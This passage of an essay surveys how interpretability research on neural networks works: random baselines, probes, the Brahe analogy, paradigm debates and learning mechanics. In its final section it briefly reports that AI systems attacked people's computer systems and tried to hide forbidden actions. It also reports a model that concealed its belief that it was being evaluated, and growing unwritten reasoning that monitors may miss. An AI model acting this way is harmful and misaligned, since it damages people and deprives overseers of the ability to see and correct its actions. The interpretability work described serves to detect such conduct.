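A network with random weights has learned nothing, so running the same analysis on it shows how much of the structure does not come from learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the replacement model, represent the activity in one layer of a network as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

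The team used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose parameters they had replaced with random values, and with the models before training. As a control, they gave a trained model new random values for every word it read, so the same word had different values each time it appeared.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them automatically. A separate language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the researchers had marked the right words in other passages. A high score means the description fits the feature.

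For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model wrongly described it as standing for a concept, "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

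Much of the structure the autoencoder found was in the text, which helps to explain the result. A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can find features that track single words, and such features are easy to describe. When the researchers removed this consistency as a control, the scores fell sharply.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. Features responded to a wider range of words in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones. The average score did not show this difference, which supports Olah and Jermyn's distrust of summary figures. Heap and colleagues did not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. Their new measure came, much as Olah and Jermyn would have hoped, from an informal observation that many features respond to only one word.

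The result weakens the case for a catalogue of labelled features more than it weakens the Dallas study. The study's evidence for the Texas step is that a swap predictably changed the trained model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A plausible label alone could not provide that evidence, and a random network doesn't answer "Austin", so a swap would have no such answer to change.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues wanted researchers to routinely make comparisons with random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested so many spots that some passed by chance, and had left out the usual correction for this.

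Méloux and colleagues proposed a simple test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many random versions of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. They tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activity. The first probes used the activity of a language model called BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed the test.

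Another experiment, on a small Pythia model, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the values that represent the words, before any further layer had processed them, the probes explained about 45% of the variation. After those values passed through random layers, the probes explained about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something. But a researcher who compared the model only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much those layers contributed.

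One reply is that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption can cover an attribution graph on its own, but not the claim that a mechanism operates in the model, even if the claim concerns only one prompt.

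### Several explanations for one behaviour

Comparison with random networks doesn't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, a system receives an input of 0 or 1, and two parts, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1.

If a researcher switches B off, the output is still correct, so A looks like the whole mechanism. If the researcher switches A off instead, B looks like the whole mechanism. The two explanations are equally simple and accurate, but both are incomplete. The researcher can show this by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, but it would stay 0 if B were the whole mechanism. Setting B to 1 instead shows that A isn't the whole mechanism either.

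Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, yet sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by changing a different part of the model. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined.

Replacing the Texas features with California ones is more informative than just switching them off. The swap shows that the Texas features affect the answer, but they may not be the only route to it, and the researchers also reported a direct connection from Dallas. It is obvious which interventions will distinguish between the explanations in the tiny example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

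### Data without the right concepts

Even complete and accurate data may not lead to understanding. In the 2014 parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, J. W. Brown imagined a researcher who studies a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. The ones that can't display video all have damaged video cards, so the researcher concludes that the card is necessary for video. This conclusion is true but hardly explains how a computer works. Brown thought neuroscience was in a similar position, with many effects and no strong standard model to explain them.

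Jonas and Kording carried out a version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used common neuroscience methods to analyse a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They had a perfect map of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them at every moment. The behaviours they studied were the chip starting three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

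First they disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. Another 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the game happened to need at that stage. It would therefore be badly wrong to call some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to.

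Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Some results were correct. One analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the results described how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which electrical engineering students routinely learn.

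Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more could not have helped. They wrote that a better theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. This is close to Northrop's view that explanation needs concepts that observation doesn't supply. It also counts against any version of the developmental claim in which a theory emerges once the collection is large enough.

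Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is not a processor, and that their experiment was limited because starting a game uses many operations at once. They thought that disabling transistors would have told them much more if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have more control. They can write any prompt and change one word of it, as they did with Dallas and Oakland, and their swaps test a specific prediction about what the model will say. However, Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had failed because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked, while nobody has a comparable account of a language model to check an attribution graph against.

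## Whether AI research is at a Tycho Brahe stage

Researchers can also study a language model without looking inside it. Anyone who can type a prompt can observe its behaviour, and some researchers think collecting observations should start there.

### Cataloguing what models do

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) describes a hypothetical new kind of model, the "Newformer", released by a company. It beats existing models on most tests, but its design is so different that the usual tools for looking inside models don't work on it. Nobody can afford to train another one, and smaller versions behave differently.

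They would start by asking which behaviours the Newformer shares with older models, such as repeating phrases too often or copying from the prompt when it paraphrases. A milder version of this had already happened when transformers, the design behind today's language models, replaced recurrent networks. Some tools for examining the older networks became useless before anyone had explained how those networks worked. A list of behaviours is more likely to stay useful after a change of design than a list of circuits is.

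A model's behaviour can also suggest what to look for inside it. In 2019 researchers noticed that transformers copy words from earlier in the text. This helped others find the attention heads (units within an attention layer) that do the copying, and then "induction heads", which continue more abstract patterns. Holtzman and colleagues argued that without such observations of behaviour, researchers don't know what they are trying to explain.

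They defined a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input, such as whether it will get stuck repeating itself. A rule explains more if it removes more uncertainty about the output:

information gained = H(output) − H(output, given the rule's prediction).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions and "no" to the other half. Without a rule, there is one bit of uncertainty about each answer. A rule that always predicts the answer removes the whole bit, and one that does no better than a coin flip removes none of it. A model with no randomness is itself a perfect rule by this measure, but using it as the rule explains nothing, so Holtzman and colleagues also wanted rules that are short to state. Together, these two criteria give collectors a standard for deciding which entries to keep, which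 Bacon's collectors mostly lacked.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who runs the Physics of Language Models project, objects that watching finished models is like research on animal behaviour. He thinks that finding laws requires controlled training, in which the researcher chooses all the data. In one experiment, he and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models memorised it but mostly couldn't answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. When the same facts appeared in several wordings, the models could answer. Outsiders would find this very hard to discover by questioning a commercial model, because they don't know how often a fact appeared in its training data or in what words.

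Holtzman and colleagues ruled out this approach for the Newformer by supposing that its smaller versions behave differently. So the disagreement is largely about whether the small models researchers can afford to train behave like the large ones people use.

### Liu's comparison with Brahe

Ziming Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, wrote that AI "largely remains at the Tycho stage" and has yet to reach its Kepler and Newton stages. Liu thought even its observation was primitive, because most people record only a few measures of performance.

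Liu blamed publishing habits, because a paper usually needs either better performance or a good story. One kind of good story is a phenomenon that appears in many settings, which takes a lot of work to show. Another is a surprise such as grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. Researchers tend to discard observations that fit neither pattern, and Liu admitted discarding many fascinating ones.

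If this is right, the published record is a poor sample of what researchers have seen. Brahe, by contrast, recorded the unremarkable parts of the planets' paths too.

Liu wanted people to collect phenomena in toy models, which are networks small enough to train on an ordinary computer. One example is a network that learns to add hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers usually drop a toy model once it has shown the effect they wanted. Liu wanted them to keep playing with it, describe it in as many ways as they can, and publish incomplete results with the raw data. Someone else might then connect the phenomenon to another one, and a third person might work out a theory of both.

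This resembles Du Fay's exploratory experiments more than Bacon's storehouse, because Liu wants a question or a hypothesis to guide the work. Liu also makes the developmental claim, predicting that enough insights will eventually cause a sudden change like percolation, where adding links one by one abruptly connects a whole network. Liu offers this as a belief and gives little argument for it.

In a later post, *What's the difference* (2026), Liu answered people who doubt that we can learn about large models from toy ones. As models grow, a phenomenon may become stronger, fade, or turn into something else. The doubters focus on fading, while Liu is betting on the other two outcomes and would side with the doubters if everything faded. The bet is therefore testable, but academics can't afford to train the largest models, so they would need companies to share them or at least report what they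 observe.

### What there is to measure

Astronomers in Brahe's time agreed that they should measure the positions of planets. AI researchers have at least one such quantity, loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's loss is higher when it gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. With enough data and training, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower. But two models with the same loss may work quite differently inside.

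Researchers have plenty of data about the inside of neural networks. Liu pointed out that they can in principle record every weight (an adjustable number in the network) and every neuron throughout training. They also know exactly how training changes the weights, because they wrote the rule. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the main obstacle is complexity, because nothing about the learning process is hidden.

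The comparison with Brahe fails here because he could see only where a planet appeared in the sky, and nobody knew the law governing its motion. A researcher with a neural network has the equivalent of Newton's laws from the start, but lacks a useful description at a level between single weights and the whole network. Liu thought neurons and weights were clear enough, but asked how to define a circuit or a module and what to measure about one. Liu wrote "I still have no clue" about how to connect the levels.

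Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make the related point that interpretability uses empirical methods on a formal system. A network's calculations follow from its weights and input, much as a theorem follows from axioms. Researchers still experiment on networks because a full list of the calculations would be far too long to understand. A mathematician may similarly compute many examples before attempting a proof. Unlike astronomers, interpretability researchers can know each calculation exactly and still be unsure whether their summary of it will hold for the next prompt.

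Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to state how uncertain their results are. Kepler gave up a model that disagreed with Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes because he trusted that Brahe's errors were smaller. When an explanation of a neural network doesn't match the network, a researcher can often blame the tool. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. As a warning, it cites neuroscience, where research groups that analysed the same data to answer the same question got different results.

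### Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. The field may still seem pre-paradigmatic if its researchers can't agree on what a circuit is.

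Interpretability researchers took from neuroscience the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. Many of their methods also come from neuroscience. They look for the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning brain tissue. Researchers in both fields also admire similar results. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers reported one that responds to Donald Trump.

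Sharkey divided the field's history into waves, or small paradigms within the large one. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain some interpretable structure. This wave ran into trouble because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022, when researchers took up the idea of superposition, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They turned to sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

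By 2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. An autoencoder with too few features misses some, but with more, they split into narrower ones, so it is hard to say which are the real units. Practical results were also mixed, and he thought a negative report from Google DeepMind had finally tipped the second wave into crisis. The company's researchers had found that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did.

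As a possible solution, Sharkey suggested splitting up a network's weights instead of its activity. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one prompt. For example, removing the part that stores the sky's color shouldn't affect prompts that don't use that fact. The researcher Adam Shai replied that this sounded much like the existing approach, applied to weights instead of activity. Sharkey answered that he hadn't called it a new paradigm and that it kept most of the second wave's ideas.

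Sharkey also conceded that we could validly call interpretability pre-paradigmatic if we count it as part of machine learning rather than neuroscience, because researchers there have had to fight for an agreed set of facts and methods. He acknowledged that the choice between these views is partly subjective. A commenter with a background in neuroscience added that some of the methods interpretability shares with neuroscience prove little, since scientists in nearly every field increase or reduce something to see what happens.

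Shai suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean only that it has no good paradigm. Daniel Tan, who had already argued for that view, suggested saying that instead. Another commenter, TsviBT, wanted a single word for fields with no good and relevant paradigm, because they have other things in common and people need to discuss how to work in them. Tan wasn't convinced that the word would mean anything more than "no good paradigm".

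Tan's wording is better than "pre-paradigmatic" because a field can share ideas that are too loose to guide it. Many interpretability researchers expect a network to represent each concept as a direction in its activity. If they can't find a concept's direction, the idea may be wrong, their data may be poor, or the network may not use that concept. The idea therefore rules out very little in advance, although it explains successes well.

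### Returning to neurons

The theory of superposition was loose, but researchers could use it to decide what to record. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a catalogue of neurons is nearly useless and researchers should catalogue features instead. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku followed this reasoning. The strong form of the claim that interpretability is pre-theoretical is therefore false of the second wave.

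In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata writes that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early network for recognising images, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata blames problems with the network's architecture and the weak tools people used to study it. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data.

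Neurons in language models may also mix unrelated concepts less than they appear to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promoted the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

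In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published an atlas of neurons, which they consider concise enough to describe and regular enough to predict. Cammarata, who calls his own essay a working hypothesis, co-wrote the paper, so the two works do not independently support each other. Shone and Dunlap worked separately, at Anthropic.

If these researchers are right, the large catalogues of features describe units that interpretability tools imposed on the networks. Some findings would still hold, including the effect of swapping Texas for California. But the dispute is about what counts as a unit, which is the most basic decision a collector makes. Brahe and his rivals agreed on what a planet's position was. Liu's phrase therefore suits the study of loss, where people agree on what to measure, better than it suits interpretability.

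### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues predict that a theory will come from the study of training. They call it learning mechanics and want it to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They point to five kinds of progress:

- simplified networks whose learning researchers can work out exactly;
- limiting cases, such as networks of infinite width;
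- simple laws that hold for overall quantities, such as loss;
- methods for separating the effects of training settings from the rest of the process;
- behaviours that recur across many networks and tasks.

One of their laws concerns the size of the steps in training. Each step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ, called its sharpness, and the step size is η. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so training approaches the bottom only if the sharpness is below 2/η. For a step size of 0.01, that limit is 200. At a sharpness of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far away. At 250, it is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away.

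Training can work even when the sharpness does not stay safely below the limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, who also co-wrote the learning mechanics paper, and his colleagues measured the sharpness in real networks trained on all the data at every step. It typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. They can predict roughly where the sharpness will settle from the step size alone, even though a network's loss is much more complicated than a bowl.

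Simon and colleagues put this finding in the same category as Kepler's laws. The comparison is fair in that Cohen and colleagues found the regularity by measurement, before anyone had a good explanation for it. But they knew to measure sharpness and compare it with 2/η because of existing mathematics about optimisation. They did not find the regularity in a catalogue of features.

Most of the other evidence for learning mechanics also comes from mathematics, physics and controlled experiments. The last kind of progress, which includes evidence that different models develop similar representations, is the most closely linked to interpretability. Olah and his colleagues made much the same claim in 2020 after examining features and circuits. A catalogue could therefore help researchers see what a theory has to explain, even if the theory's concepts come from elsewhere.

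Simon and colleagues mainly want learning mechanics to describe averages and other overall statistics. A successful theory might therefore explain how fast a model learns without explaining how it produces the answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They expect interpretability to remain useful for that reason, and hope a theory of training will give it firmer foundations.

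Their forecast rests partly on history. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics, but these examples were again chosen because a theory followed. The partial results are better evidence, since some already help developers decide how to divide computing power between larger models and more data. Even so, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in the daily work of building networks, which is still largely trial and error.

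### Training as evolution

Naomi Saphra also wants researchers to study training, but for a reason from biology. Biologists explain many traits by how they evolved, and Saphra argues that interpretability researchers should explain a network's structures, including any vestigial ones, by how they developed.

In 2023 Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model. At one point in training, some attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, and the model's grasp of grammar improved soon afterwards. This timing suggested that the heads were responsible, so the researchers trained other copies while discouraging the heads from specialising in this way. Those copies did not develop the same grammatical abilities. However, discouraging the specialisation only briefly, early in training, produced a better model. The specialisation had apparently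 been competing with some other useful way of processing text.

A catalogue of features from the fully trained BERT would not include the order of events or the competition. Hempel's social scientists had the same problem when a census left out the variable they needed. Interpretability researchers have better evidence than biologists, who have only an incomplete fossil record, because they can save copies of a network throughout training and repeat the training with one thing changed. But they have to save the copies before they know which moments will matter.

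Darwin used a classification that others had made without any idea of evolution, so a theory of how networks develop might also use existing catalogues. But neither Saphra's work on BERT nor learning mechanics began with one.

### Anthropic's new priorities

For several years Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known group trying to explain networks completely. It mainly aimed to break a model into interpretable parts and describe how they work together to produce behaviour. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey announced that this was no longer the team's main focus. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described that change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

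Anthropic's team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training and how they think at several levels of abstraction.

This work had become more urgent. Claude and other AI systems had recently attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems in future.

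One newer tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn internal activity into a written description, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. They rewarded both copies according to the accuracy of the reconstruction. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

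The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The tool can add a great many records very quickly, but even a true description only identifies what a model is representing at some moment and doesn't explain how the model computed it.

The change of priorities is weak evidence against the developmental claim. People with excellent access to the models and years of experience no longer treat a full explanation as their main goal, but they might have made the same choice if a theory were ten years away and the safety problems were closer. Cammarata, meanwhile, thinks the outlook for explaining networks is much better than he had feared, and wants researchers to use large numbers of AI agents to study neurons and circuits directly.
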